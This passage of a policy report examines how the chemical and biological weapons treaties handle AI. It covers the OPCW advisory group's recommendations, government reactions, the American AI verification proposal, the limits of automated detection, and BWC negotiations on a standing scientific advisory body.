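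The wider claim that AI reduces the need for expertise has the least direct support. The group wrote that automation may "deskill" complex tasks, but its source, *The Convergence of AI and Synthetic Biology* by Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues (2025), is about biology rather than chemistry. The group also described AI agents that pursue a goal for long periods and work out solutions with little guidance, but gave no source for that paragraph. The claim is plausible, but it is best read as informed expectation, and the group worded most of that section with "may" and "could".

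### Where signs of misuse would appear

Arms control has traditionally depended on physical traces. Someone orders an unusual chemical, imports a special reactor or builds a plant with more ventilation than its stated purpose requires. The group argued that as more of the work moves onto computers, the early signs may appear there first. It described several patterns:

- requests about scheduled or highly toxic chemicals with no legitimate purpose;
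- repeated or escalating high-risk requests to design software;
- access that hides who the user is;
- rapid work on new ingredients or intermediate chemicals with no clear commercial or scientific reason.

The sources for these patterns are general, including a review of the literature on AI risks and draft US government guidance on preventing misuse of AI models. Nobody cited in this part of the report had tested the patterns on real records from a chemistry platform to see how many dangerous and innocent users they would flag.

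Some cases would certainly be innocent. A researcher working on an antidote to nerve agents has to look up nerve agents, and a pesticide company may try hundreds of new and fairly poisonous molecules in a month without telling anyone why. The first pattern depends mostly on whether the purpose is "legitimate", which is rarely clear from a computer log. This is the general purpose criterion applied where an inspector has no stock of chemicals to measure.

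Spotting the warning signs also requires access to the records. A company that runs its software on its own servers can look for odd behaviour, but much of the software in this field, including open-source programs that anyone can install, runs on the customer's computers, so its makers have no logs to examine. The group listed these kinds of software in its chapter on synthesis but did not discuss how they affect its warning signs. The signs could still help a cloud laboratory or an online service, which receives the requests directly.

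### The 16 recommendations

The group sorted its advice under five headings.

| Heading | Numbers | Main advice to the OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 1–2 | Keep following AI and automated laboratories |
| Outreach and engagement | 3–6 | Work with outside bodies, developers and publishers; list software vendors; draw up signs of misuse |
| Verification | 7–9 | Use AI to process declarations, spot anomalies and identify chemicals |
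| Readiness and training | 10–14 | Hire specialists; build training simulations and an internal chatbot; map unknown agents |
| Capacity building | 15–16 | Train member states and pair experienced ones with newcomers |

The group was temporary, and AI moves too fast for a single report to stay current. The group therefore first recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring AI through regular staff assessments, expert meetings, small groups of board members or some mixture of these. This would cost little and is hard to oppose, but the recommendation specifies neither a timetable nor any development that would require anyone to act.

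The second recommendation is more specific. The group wants the OPCW to monitor automated laboratories formally, meet the people who build them and run "targeted exercises to explore real-world use cases". The group didn't specify what an exercise would involve. OPCW staff could, for instance, agree with a cloud laboratory to send it harmless orders that ought to raise questions, and record which ones the laboratory's checks stopped. If carried out, this may be the most valuable recommendation in the report, because even a small test of that kind would give the OPCW information it can't get from published reviews.

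Recommendation 4 calls for an up-to-date list of vendors that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to vendors that give the public access without checking identities. OPCW staff would use the list to find gaps and to talk to the companies about the treaty. The group mentioned three safeguards a vendor could adopt: checking users' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals, and testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. It took the last from a proposal about biological AI models by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025).

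The list would give the OPCW people to talk to, which it needs because many software developers have probably never heard of the treaty. But the list would also show which tools are least protected, and the recommendation does not specify whether it would be public. It would not help much with open-source programs, which people can keep copying after their authors have agreed to be careful. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the OPCW could only try to persuade vendors.

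Under recommendation 6, the OPCW would turn the warning signs into a list for national authorities, possibly through workshops with experts from member states. The group wanted the list to cover not only crimes but also accidents, such as a user trusting a faulty answer and making something dangerous by mistake. It expected the OPCW to revise the list as technology changed. The present version has had little testing, so the workshops would do well to start by trying the signs on a willing company's records.

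Recommendation 14 is listed under "readiness and training" but mainly concerns threats. According to the group, thousands of chemicals related to known chemical warfare agents may be about as deadly and still fall outside present controls. It suggested that OPCW staff use AI to explore these chemicals and predict how toxic, stable and detectable the unknown ones would be. Staff would also look for ways to make known agents from ingredients that no Schedule covers, to find gaps in verification before someone else does.

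The OPCW would in effect do for defence what the company at Spiez did as a demonstration. Inspectors could prepare detectors and protective equipment in advance, and members would have better grounds for adding chemicals to the Schedules. But the results would be among the most dangerous files the OPCW held, and the recommendation contains nothing about who could read them. At a minimum, they would need to be kept on computers with no outside connection, as the OPCW already does with sensitive data. Staff would also need a way to tell which candidate chemicals were really dangerous without making them all.

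Two further recommendations, both on outreach, support these. Under recommendation 3, the OPCW would keep up its contacts with UN bodies and AI safety organisations, and under recommendation 5 it would form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.

### AI as a tool for the OPCW

The advice on using AI is more detailed and often better supported, because the group could look at the OPCW's actual problems and another agency's experience with similar ones.

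Processing declarations is the clearest example of where AI could help. About 90 member states submit declarations, and nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, including handwriting. A declaration can be half a page or more than 2,000 pages long and may be in any of six languages. Staff type the information from non-standard files into a database, which is slow and causes mistakes. The group proposed a system that would read the documents, translate them and extract the data, and a qualified person would check each record against the original. The system could then help staff notice when one country's declared exports of a chemical don't match another's declared imports.

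The group modelled this on the IAEA, which keeps its system off the internet and leaves decisions to people. It advised the OPCW to begin with a small trial. Under Recommendation 8, the OPCW would also use AI for other inspection work, such as studying satellite images of a site before a visit.

Recommendation 9 concerns detection. Instruments identify a chemical by recording its spectrum, a characteristic pattern, and comparing it with a library of known spectra. If the chemical is new, the library has no match. AI can fill some of these gaps by predicting the spectra of molecules that no laboratory has measured. It can also combine readings from different kinds of sensor, which are unlikely to make the same mistake. The group wanted the laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW to help check such models before anyone relied on them in an investigation.

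The group hoped for evidence from the OPCW's AI Research Challenge, a funding scheme with British support that chose four projects. The projects relate to predicting the properties and spectra of chemicals and to chemical forensics, which tries to trace where a sample came from. When the group reported in March 2026, it still described the results as forthcoming, so they did not inform its findings.

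The rest of this advice covers staff and training. The group proposed that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers, build virtual-reality exercises in which AI changes the scenario as inspectors respond, and give staff a secure chatbot for translation, summaries and technical questions. For member states, it proposed courses on AI and its misuse, and a "twinning" scheme to pair countries that have strong AI skills with those still developing them.

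### More about uses than threats

Seven of the 16 recommendations, numbers 7 to 13, are about the OPCW's own use of AI. Five are mainly about threats and cover automated laboratories, vendors, partnerships with developers, signs of misuse and unknown agents. The other four cover both subjects. Threats take up a smaller share of the body of the report. Passages under headings about misuse fill roughly ten of the 71 pages of findings, or about a quarter of the pages if the whole chapter on synthesis and automation is counted.

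The report contains more about virtual-reality headsets than about attackers, but this doesn't mean the group thought the threat was small. Arias's six areas largely determined how much of the report would be about risk before the group first met, since only the two on making chemicals were chiefly about risk. The OPCW can also decide how to process its own paperwork, but it has little power over software companies. The group did not estimate how much more likely misuse has become or rank the risks it described.

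### What governments did with the report

CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists the report under 3 March 2026 and the OPCW's press release under 11 March. The Executive Council was in session on 11 March, and governments began to react that day.

Korczynski (2026) welcomed the report and its 16 recommendations on Germany's behalf in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*. He was mainly interested in AI's ability to find patterns in large amounts of OPCW and public data. He also welcomed the OPCW's new AI Advisor post, the most concrete step to emerge around the time of the report. The post fits the recommendation to hire specialists, but it existed by the week the report appeared, so the OPCW had probably planned it earlier.

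India (2026) was more reserved. Its delegation began by stressing peaceful uses of chemistry and the treaty's "non-discriminatory implementation". It then "took note" of the recommendations, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them, and asked for consultations among member states on whether they were practical. Countries that buy most of their advanced technology abroad have long worried that security checks will become trade barriers. A vendor list with identity checks could revive that worry, though the twinning scheme might ease it a little.

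The report formally went back to the Scientific Advisory Board. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) lists the board's next session for 5 to 8 May 2026. Under the group's terms of reference, the board considers the findings, recommendations go to the Director-General, and the board and Director-General together review whether the group should continue. Directors-General also respond in writing to the board's session reports. In his 2025 response, Arias wrote that AI was "redefining the boundaries of scientific discovery" (OPCW, 2025). He had told the board that AI was a priority but encouraged it to keep a broad view of other technologies (OPCW, 2025).

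Arias left office a few months after the report came out. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took over in July 2026, so most of the recommendations now depend on someone who did not commission them. The OPCW had already devoted some of its training courses to new technologies and AI, according to its 2026 report to the UN on education. This is close to what the group recommended for member states, though the OPCW did not present the courses as a response to the group.

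Some officials had meanwhile begun to describe the threat in stronger terms. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* carried a British government account of an October 2026 conference on destroying chemical weapons, which Dallafior attended. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a US defence official, told the conference that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were rapidly lowering the barriers to acquiring and using chemical weapons. Her claim goes well beyond the findings of the AI group, which had found lower barriers to planning a synthesis and was tentative about the rest. The published account gives no evidence for her claim, which also groups AI with technologies that pose separate problems.

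At the OPCW's yearly conference in November 2026, the United Kingdom took a position closer to the group's. It said in a statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero that AI could help with scientific analysis and peaceful chemistry but might also alter the risk of proliferation. It urged members to use the time before the 2028 Review Conference to keep the OPCW's expertise and verification tools up to date.

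The same statement suggests that AI is a lower priority for the United Kingdom than several other issues. The United Kingdom called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty, and spent far longer on the use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine, the allegations from Sudan and the clean-up in Syria than on AI. It supported a revised 2027 budget that restores the number of industry inspections to 241 a year. It also announced new funding, none of it earmarked for AI: £350,000 for work in Syria, about £100,000 for an emergency exercise in Africa, and £230,000 for chemical safety, laboratories and technical expertise.

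## What have the biological weapons meetings heard and said about AI?

AI comes up at BWC meetings mainly in speeches and side events. It has had little effect on the text that members are negotiating, and the science section of their October 2025 draft does not mention it. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC Working Group warned delegates about viruses designed with AI. The United States proposed in September 2025 to verify the treaty with an AI system, but three months later its officials had not explained how the system would work. In principle, AI could help members check the information they already collect, but it could not substitute for the declarations and inspections that the treaty lacks.

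### Why the draft text does not name AI

The BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025 has seven paragraphs of recommendations on science. They refer to "emerging and converging technologies", a phrase that covers AI without naming it. The recommended measures are almost all voluntary. Members would monitor the risks and benefits of these technologies and share what they learned. They could also use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, to spot tools that someone might misuse. The BWC's support unit would collect the views of experts from different regions and disciplines.

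The general wording is at least partly deliberate. An earlier draft mentioned particular technologies, but in August 2025 some delegations warned that such references would soon be out of date and wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic", according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Guthrie, who wrote the report, adds that many analysts credit the treaty's long reach to its definitions, which also name no technologies.

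That argument works well for a ban, which has to cover tools nobody has invented yet, but less well for a programme of work that members will review every five years anyway. A government could fully follow the draft's advice on "emerging and converging technologies" and never look at AI. But naming AI would invite other delegations to propose their own additions, and the group has little time left to argue about a list.

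Iran would narrow the subject further. In December 2025 it argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical side belong under the CWC, not the BWC. AI design tools often work on that boundary, since a protein is both a biological product and a chemical. Guthrie objected that if CWC members likewise left chemical developments with a biological side to the BWC, neither treaty would cover the overlap.

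The United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, disagree even about voluntary codes of conduct. At the 2022 Review Conference, the United States supported the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model for codes that scientists and their institutions can adopt. In December 2025 it refused to endorse them in a paragraph that mentioned no other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference altogether. CBW Events reported that China replied that it had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and would not accept anything weaker.

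Governments have also put little in writing on science at recent sessions. The only working paper on the subject in August 2025 came from Russia and dealt with the principles of a proposed scientific advisory mechanism. When the August 2026 session opened, members had submitted only one paper on any subject, Iran's paper on attacks against peaceful medical and biological facilities. This is partly because members had discussed the role of science at earlier sessions and by 2026 were arguing over legal wording.

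### The chair's warning about AI-designed viruses

UN officials and the chair have been more willing than the drafters to talk about new technology. In December 2025 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, told the group that scientific advances would help medicine and farming but also posed serious security challenges. She called existing safeguards, including the BWC, "under-resourced and ill-equipped" to meet those challenges. At the same session, the chair complained that the treaty's budget reflected a 20th-century view of biological warfare. Neither singled out AI in the remarks that CBW Events quotes.

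The chair opened the ninth session in August 2026 by pointing to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He told delegates that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges", along with opportunities for science and medicine. He feared a gap between what the technology could do and governments' ability to understand and control it, and he presented the group's work as a way to close that gap.

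He was probably referring to research published in *Science* by Samuel King and colleagues and summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon*. They trained generative models on millions of natural genomes, used them to design complete bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and obtained 16 that worked in the laboratory. A mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural bacteriophage.

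This is stronger evidence than the 2021 Spiez experiment in one important way, because the scientists made and tested what the software designed. It shows that AI can help design a whole working virus, not just a single gene or protein. But these viruses attack bacteria, and the experiment did not show that the same method could produce a virus that infects people, spreads between them and makes them ill. Like the Spiez team, the researchers were specialists, not beginners.

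In a comment published alongside the research, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote that scientists can now compose viral genomes with AI but that no governance exists to steer this safely. The chair made much the same point, though he was speaking for himself and not for the members, and he was also trying to hurry them along. His remarks had little visible effect, since the objections to informally agreed text began the same day.

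### What experts have told delegates

Much of the detailed discussion takes place at events that UNIDIR organises with the BWC's support unit. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) describes one of these, an online briefing in November 2025 on AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms. The briefing covered what these tools can do now, how people might misuse them, how governments are responding and what this means for the treaty. Speakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British research institute), RAND Europe, SynBio Africa and University College Cork made recommendations.

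A second briefing followed on 5 February 2026, four days before the group's eighth session. It covered "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which can help with many stages of biological research. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers asked for concrete problems and practical responses rather than a survey of trends. Speakers from the EU's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge discussed rules that vary with risk and oversight that anticipates new abilities. They also considered how countries could cooperate on safety without losing access to peaceful biotechnology. The organisers hoped the discussion would help the diplomats who assist the chair on science.

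By August 2026, the emphasis had moved to tools that governments and companies could use. At a UNIDIR dialogue that month, speakers presented RAND's Risk Index Observatory, which grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk. Governments can use the grades to concentrate on the few tools with dangerous abilities and leave ordinary research alone, which they couldn't do with a blanket restriction. This works only if somebody tests the tools well and retests them as they improve.

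Another project deals with a later step, obtaining the DNA for a dangerous gene designed on a computer. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, offers these companies an open-source basis for checking orders against sequences that pose a risk. It also maps the rules that apply to them across more than 50 regulatory frameworks. Speakers thought such tools could help members carry out their duty under Article IV to enforce the ban at home. Governments could start using them before the negotiations finish.

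### The American verification proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". He blamed COVID-19 on reckless experiments abroad, a disputed claim, and said many countries were still doing very risky research. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

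Arms control specialists had not expected this, because the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss verification since. But the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the government published no plan to go with it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a writer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, adds that Trump improvised on nuclear weapons and AI but not on verification. The writer took this as a sign that Trump knew less about it.

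Specialists disagreed about how to respond. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged treaty members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening. This has some merit, because Trump's public request for verification has made it harder for his own diplomats to refuse to discuss it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, and several individual experts cautiously outlined what AI might do. The Trench waited to see whether the government would produce a proposal that anyone could examine.

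The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the BWC Working Group in December, though its Geneva mission briefed several governments beforehand. On 15 December it held a lunchtime side event with Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, as the main speaker. The official flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of "What exactly is AI?" and of how AI could help combat biological threats and strengthen the treaty.

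DiNanno listed several possible uses:

- helping governments gather information for their annual reports under the treaty and fill in the forms;
- flagging research that might cause concern;
- monitoring supply chains, detecting an attack early and investigating who was responsible;
- improving the checks that companies make on orders for DNA.

These are sensible ideas, but most would help governments carry out the treaty at home or prepare for an attack, rather than verify that other governments are keeping their promises. DiNanno suggested only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and when he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he did not connect it with AI. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how officials would prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and keep people's confidence in it. According to The Trench, the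 speakers avoided the questions.

Giving the speech at a side event also limited what it could achieve. Senior US officials had addressed BWC delegates in official sessions in 2001, 2009 and 2011. DiNanno might not have been able to do so that day, because a Russian procedural objection reduced the official meeting to a formality. But the United States had announced the side event days earlier, and it could have submitted a paper to the BWC Working Group the week before.

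In February 2026, the State Department held another lunch, "BWC Industry and AI", where company experts were to discuss how to use AI to improve the treaty and how to manage the biological risks that AI creates. The description on UNODA's meeting page does not mention verification.

In the official session that week, the United States took a position on verification that had little to do with AI. Members broadly agree that a new group, open to all of them, should study verification after the next Review Conference. The United States wanted that group to look only at Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include the treaty's promises of scientific cooperation, and others pointed out that further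 articles also contain prohibitions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. AI could not settle either dispute, because they are about what governments will allow to be checked and how firmly they will commit themselves.

Other governments said little publicly about the AI idea before the December side event, according to The Trench. In a November 2025 policy paper, China instead called for a negotiated, legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Under this approach, members would first agree on obligations and powers, and could then decide whether AI would help. India has asked that any verification arrangement treat all members equally. That might be hard with an AI system, because it would have far more information about some countries than others.

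### What an AI system could detect

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that an AI system cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret information. This seems right, and it means the quality of the information matters more than the choice of AI model.

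The most obvious material for software to analyse is the confidence-building measures, the annual reports that members file on relevant laboratories and activities. By 9 December 2025, a record 117 of the 189 members had submitted reports for the year, which left nothing to analyse from the other 72. Software could translate the reports, compare them with earlier years and detect that a laboratory had disappeared from the list. But members designed the reports to build trust, and they are widely accepted to contain too little detail to judge whether a country is complying. A government with a secret weapons programme would also leave it out of its report.

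The system could also search scientific papers, company records and other public sources for activities that a country had not reported. Some delegations raised concerns about using open sources when the BWC Working Group discussed verification in August 2025. One foreseeable problem is that a country whose scientists publish freely could look more suspicious than a secretive one, because the software would find more to flag.

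Researchers from VERTIC, a verification organisation, and King's College London have examined what information would be needed. Using a method from IAEA nuclear safeguards, they mapped how several hypothetical weapons programmes would go from obtaining an agent to turning it into a weapon, and listed what an outsider might observe along the way. UNIDIR reported after its August 2026 dialogue that the researchers then compared these signs with what members already report and found important gaps. AI cannot fill such gaps by analysing the same reports.

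AI might do more inside a factory. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical plants can compare the quantity of material going in with the quantity coming out, but this works badly in biology because living organisms multiply and die. In a German project called VERIBIO, researchers at two universities in Hamburg are training an AI model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process and detect when it changes. A change could mean that somebody has replaced the usual strain with one that makes a harmful agent. The researchers also want to protect the company's confidential details. Without that protection, companies would resist monitoring.

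The work is at an early stage, and UNIDIR's account gives no error rates. The method would help only at plants where a government had agreed to monitoring, so it would not detect a hidden laboratory. Even at a monitored plant, a change in the fingerprint might have an innocent cause, such as a mutation, a new supply of nutrients or a faulty sensor.

Suppose that monitors watched 5,000 production runs a year and the model wrongly flagged one in every hundred. It would raise 50 false alarms a year even if nobody was breaking the treaty. If one run really had been diverted and the model caught it, that warning would be one of about 51. Making the model less sensitive would cut false alarms, but it would also make the model more likely to miss real cheating. These figures are invented, but any system that searches for something very rare has this problem.

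A factory manager can check a false alarm by taking another sample, but a false alarm about a government may amount to accusing it of breaking one of the most serious bans in international law. The BWC has no inspectors to investigate. The CWC is better placed to use AI in this way because the OPCW already has declarations to compare and staff who can follow up on a discrepancy.

Guthrie asked in CBW Events whether a shared system would learn from governments' classified information, which might then leak. He also doubted that members would trust conclusions if nobody could see how the system had reached them. A government accused of cheating would certainly ask for that explanation. For now, it is more realistic to have AI help human analysts sort documents and choose questions to put to other governments, and never to count its output as a finding in itself.

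### The fear of losing access to technology

Some developing countries worry that security checks will become trade barriers. Their concern is based on Article X of the BWC, which gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Some delegations argue that economic sanctions and refusals of export licences for peaceful goods violate that right. Exporting countries answer that much of the same equipment could also be used in a weapons programme and that they must be free to decide what to sell.

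In Guthrie's accounts of the sessions, this argument is about materials and technology in general, but it applies readily to AI. If governments decide that an AI design tool is dangerous, they may restrict who can use it, and companies may refuse customers from countries they consider risky. Researchers in poorer countries would then lose a tool because of a threat they did nothing to create. The research behind the AI-designed viruses in the chair's warning, for example, could also lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections.

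The risk is real despite this concern, and some of the governments that raise the concern may also want to avoid scrutiny. Exporters can reasonably check the customers of the most dangerous tools, but they could answer much of the complaint by applying the same checks in every country and explaining their refusals. A graded scale like RAND's could also help, as long as governments do not use high grades for some tools as an excuse to restrict tools with lower grades.

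Both sides have shown some willingness to accept each other's priorities. When members discussed science in August 2025, some delegations stressed new threats and others stressed access and assistance, but neither group criticised the other. The BWC Working Group's mandate also requires its proposals to support economic and technological development. Delegations have found it harder to agree on specific wording. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 they agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers only after rewriting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had accepted, and that one of its two sub-paragraphs was still unresolved when the session ended.

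## Can the biological convention get a standing body to assess AI?

The BWC could have a standing body of scientific advisers soon after its 2027 Review Conference, but any one member can still stop it. Delegations have provisionally agreed on most of the design. Experts would report on new technology every year, with AI as one subject among many. The Working Group must adopt the whole plan by consensus in its final week, in December 2026, and the Review Conference must then decide to set up the body. Russia, Iran and the United States all object to parts of the text.

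Members have to take account of new science, but nobody is currently responsible for working out what a new technology means for the treaty. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, called for a dedicated body to assess new science systematically and advise members continuously.

The idea of a standing body predates the current worry about AI. A 2016 meeting summary by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, lists a Russian proposal for a scientific advisory committee and a US paper on how to make science reviews effective. Both governments now object to parts of the plan, but their objections seem to be more about who controls the expert advice than about having it.

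### How the proposed body would work

In the early talks, some delegations wanted a small committee of experts, and others wanted a body open to every member. CBW Events reported that by 2024 most delegations that stated a preference were happy with a hybrid, because it included what they wanted even if it also included things they liked less.

The larger part of the hybrid is the Review Group, which would be open to all members. Governments would have 60 days to tell the BWC's support unit which experts they had appointed, and the group would then begin work. It would meet in Geneva for four days a year to discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and any others that members approved. A chair and two vice-chairs would lead the mechanism. These details come from the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a transcript of the talks on 18 August 2026. Speech-recognition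 software produced it, so it is not an official record.

The Reporting Committee, with up to 25 experts, would do most of the writing. In February 2026 delegations leaned towards having governments nominate candidates and the chair of the mechanism draw up a list from them, which the Review Conference would adopt as a package. The experts would serve in their own capacity, like those on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Under the text before delegates in August, the committee would meet in Geneva twice a year for three days, and online in between. Member states' regular dues would cover the cost.

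Temporary working groups would take on narrower questions for a fixed period. They would normally need 60 days' notice, but their members could agree to start sooner. CBW Events reported that delegations first discussed an exception for "emergency" meetings but dropped it because they would have had to define an emergency.

Every year the Reporting Committee would send its report to all members. Before each Review Conference, the support unit would put the reports since the last one into a single document. This is how Pakistan, which led the small-group talks on science, explained the text in a United Nations transcript of 19 August. (CBW Events instead names the Review Group as the body that reports.)

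That day, delegations also deleted the words "upon their request" from the text on the body's reports to members. South Korea proposed the deletion, and Russia agreed, provided that the body acted within its terms of reference. The experts could therefore warn members about an AI tool without waiting for a request, which would help if no government had noticed the tool.

### An AI model goes through the system

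Suppose that in February 2029 a company releases an AI model that can design viruses for a much wider range of hosts than earlier models could. If the 2027 Review Conference has already made AI in biology one of the body's themes, the Review Group can discuss the model at its next meeting. If not, members first have to approve it as an extra topic, and they still disagree about what they may decide between Review Conferences.

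The Review Group meets in June and hears from the company, virologists and firms that make DNA to order. Its experts can't agree whether the designs would work in a laboratory, so the chair proposes a temporary working group. Under one option delegations have discussed, known as a silence procedure, the chair would write to all members, and the new group would go ahead unless somebody objected by a deadline. With 60 days' notice, the group could start in September.

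The Reporting Committee uses the group's findings in its annual report, which members receive in December. The committee might conclude that the model helps skilled laboratories, that the experts disagree about whether it helps beginners, and that DNA firms should update their checks. Each government would then decide what to do, if anything.

That takes ten months if everything goes well. If the company releases the model in July, just after the Review Group has met, a full assessment might not arrive until December 2030, 17 months later. The company may well have replaced the model by then, so the body would be better at judging kinds of tools than particular products. With six days of formal meetings a year, the committee would also have to rely on tests run by others.

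The silence procedure also has a weakness, because a single government could stop the temporary group by objecting, and it might be the government of the country where the company is based.

### A rehearsal in Trieste

The academies' network tried out the idea in Trieste, Italy, in February 2024. For two days, 38 experts from 32 countries simulated a BWC advisory body examining AI, but they made no recommendations.

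The trial showed that it is practical to bring together scientists from many countries to examine AI for the treaty. Two days is not much, but it is a third of the formal meeting time the real committee would have each year for all its subjects.

The trial can't show whether such a body would give governments useful advice, because the participants did not have to agree on any. Experts who get on well in a discussion may disagree once they have to recommend something, especially if the advice would be awkward for the governments that nominated them. The participants also did not have to deal with the questions that have held up the real negotiation, such as who chooses the experts and who receives their reports. A second trial could test more of this if governments nominated the participants and the organisers required a written recommendation.

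### From the 2022 mandate to 93.5 per cent

Members came quite close to creating the body at the 2022 Review Conference, according to Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference. They gave the task to the BWC Working Group instead. They urged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, according to the mandate reproduced in the group's 2025 draft report.

The December 2024 session ended without agreement. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2025, two in August and one in December. In August, delegations received the first draft that combined all the proposals, and in December they began marking the parts they had agreed on. They still missed the deadline, so they added a week of talks in February 2026 by taking a week from the session planned for August.

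Delegations then seemed to make quick progress. At the start of the February session, they had agreed, formally or informally, on about 60 per cent of the text. They reached 75 per cent by the end of that week and 93.5 per cent by 21 August.

These percentages measure the amount of text, not how hard it will be to agree on the rest. A long paragraph on training courses adds far more to them than the words "by consensus", which could decide whether the science body survives. A United Nations transcript of the closing meeting shows the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, comparing the remaining work to the last steps of a climb in the Himalayas. A day earlier, he had told delegates he had no doubt some of them would reopen agreed text in December, according to the United Nations (2026).

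Before the August session, CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections at recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries had met a week earlier and agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. But in August the United States also refused to agree on several points, sometimes alone.

### Who must agree to what

"Consensus" causes trouble in two places. One is the experts' own reports, which some delegations wanted the experts to adopt by consensus. Many of those delegations would accept a report that sets out the experts' differing views. Such a report is better for a subject like AI, where the evidence is often thin and specialists disagree in good faith. If all 25 experts had to agree, one could block a warning that the other 24 supported.

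The other issue is how governments make decisions. Russia has linked parts of the science text to the principle of consensus, while Germany asked to keep the words "by consensus" in square brackets, which mark them as not agreed. Supporters of the consensus rule see it as the basis of cooperation between states, but critics say it gives every state a veto. Some also think that the BWC Working Group should not tell a future Review Conference how to make its decisions.

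The dispute matters because delegations have provisionally agreed that each Review Conference will decide whether to renew the body's mandate. If renewal requires consensus, a government that disliked a report could try to close the body a few years later. In February, some delegations preferred to let the body continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, which would have protected it better.

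Russia also used the science text as leverage in another dispute. On 18 August it refused to confirm informally agreed passages on the body's leadership, topics and replacement experts until other delegations confirmed a paragraph on verification. This appears to be the paragraph in which the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding" the day before. Russia argued that if delegations had accepted the wording informally, they should have no trouble confirming it. The chair replied that only Russia was following this logic. Most of the passages had been confirmed by the end of the week, but Russia could do the same again in December, when there will be less time to wait.

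### What the yearly meeting may do

Russia, Cuba and Iran do not want the annual Meeting of States Parties to take charge of the experts' advice. Russia cited Article XII of the treaty, which assigns the review of new science to the Review Conference. Iran wanted the Reporting Committee to send its findings to the Review Group, which would consider them and then advise the Review Conference. Cuba said it could not accept a reference to the annual meeting and thought the extra paragraph on reports unnecessary.

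The United Kingdom replied that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama, Germany, South Korea and Singapore also wanted members to hear from the experts every year. They have the better case, since Article XII does not forbid governments to read about new science before a Review Conference. Their case is particularly strong for AI, because a tool may appear and become obsolete between two conferences.

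Delegations agreed on who would receive the committee's reports by leaving out the yearly meeting. The committee will send its reports to "states parties", and the Review Conference will receive a compilation of them. States parties will get the advice on time, and Russia, Cuba and Iran have not conceded that the yearly meeting has any new powers.

This solution does not work for decisions, because somebody has to make them. Members may need to create a temporary working group, fill a vacancy or deal with a task on which the Review Conference failed to agree. The yearly meeting has taken on such a task before. The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a work programme, so it passed the job to the 2017 meeting, which adopted one. But on 21 August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Russia accepted a paragraph on replacing experts only on condition that it left out the words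 allowing the yearly meeting to replace them. Members will instead meet "informally" to choose a replacement, possibly online to save money.

### Choosing the experts

The United States alone opposes any reference to fair geographical representation and gender balance on the Reporting Committee. On 18 August its delegate said only that the United States would prefer to leave the language out, the same position it took in February.

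Uganda, which has frequent disease outbreaks, said it would be shocked if experts met to discuss problems that affected it without anyone to represent it. Panama pointed out that Latin America, Africa and Europe are vulnerable in different ways. Niger wanted the text to guarantee fair representation, not just aim for it. Iran and Russia supported the geographical wording but preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women over "gender balance". Spain said that "gender balance" was already a concession.

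There are practical as well as political reasons for geographical balance. Specialists in advanced AI are concentrated in a few countries, so a committee chosen only for technical knowledge of AI might include few people who know how a laboratory in Kampala gets its equipment or how an outbreak there would first be detected. Such local conditions affect how dangerous an AI tool would be. The committee has 25 places, which is enough to include people with both kinds of knowledge.

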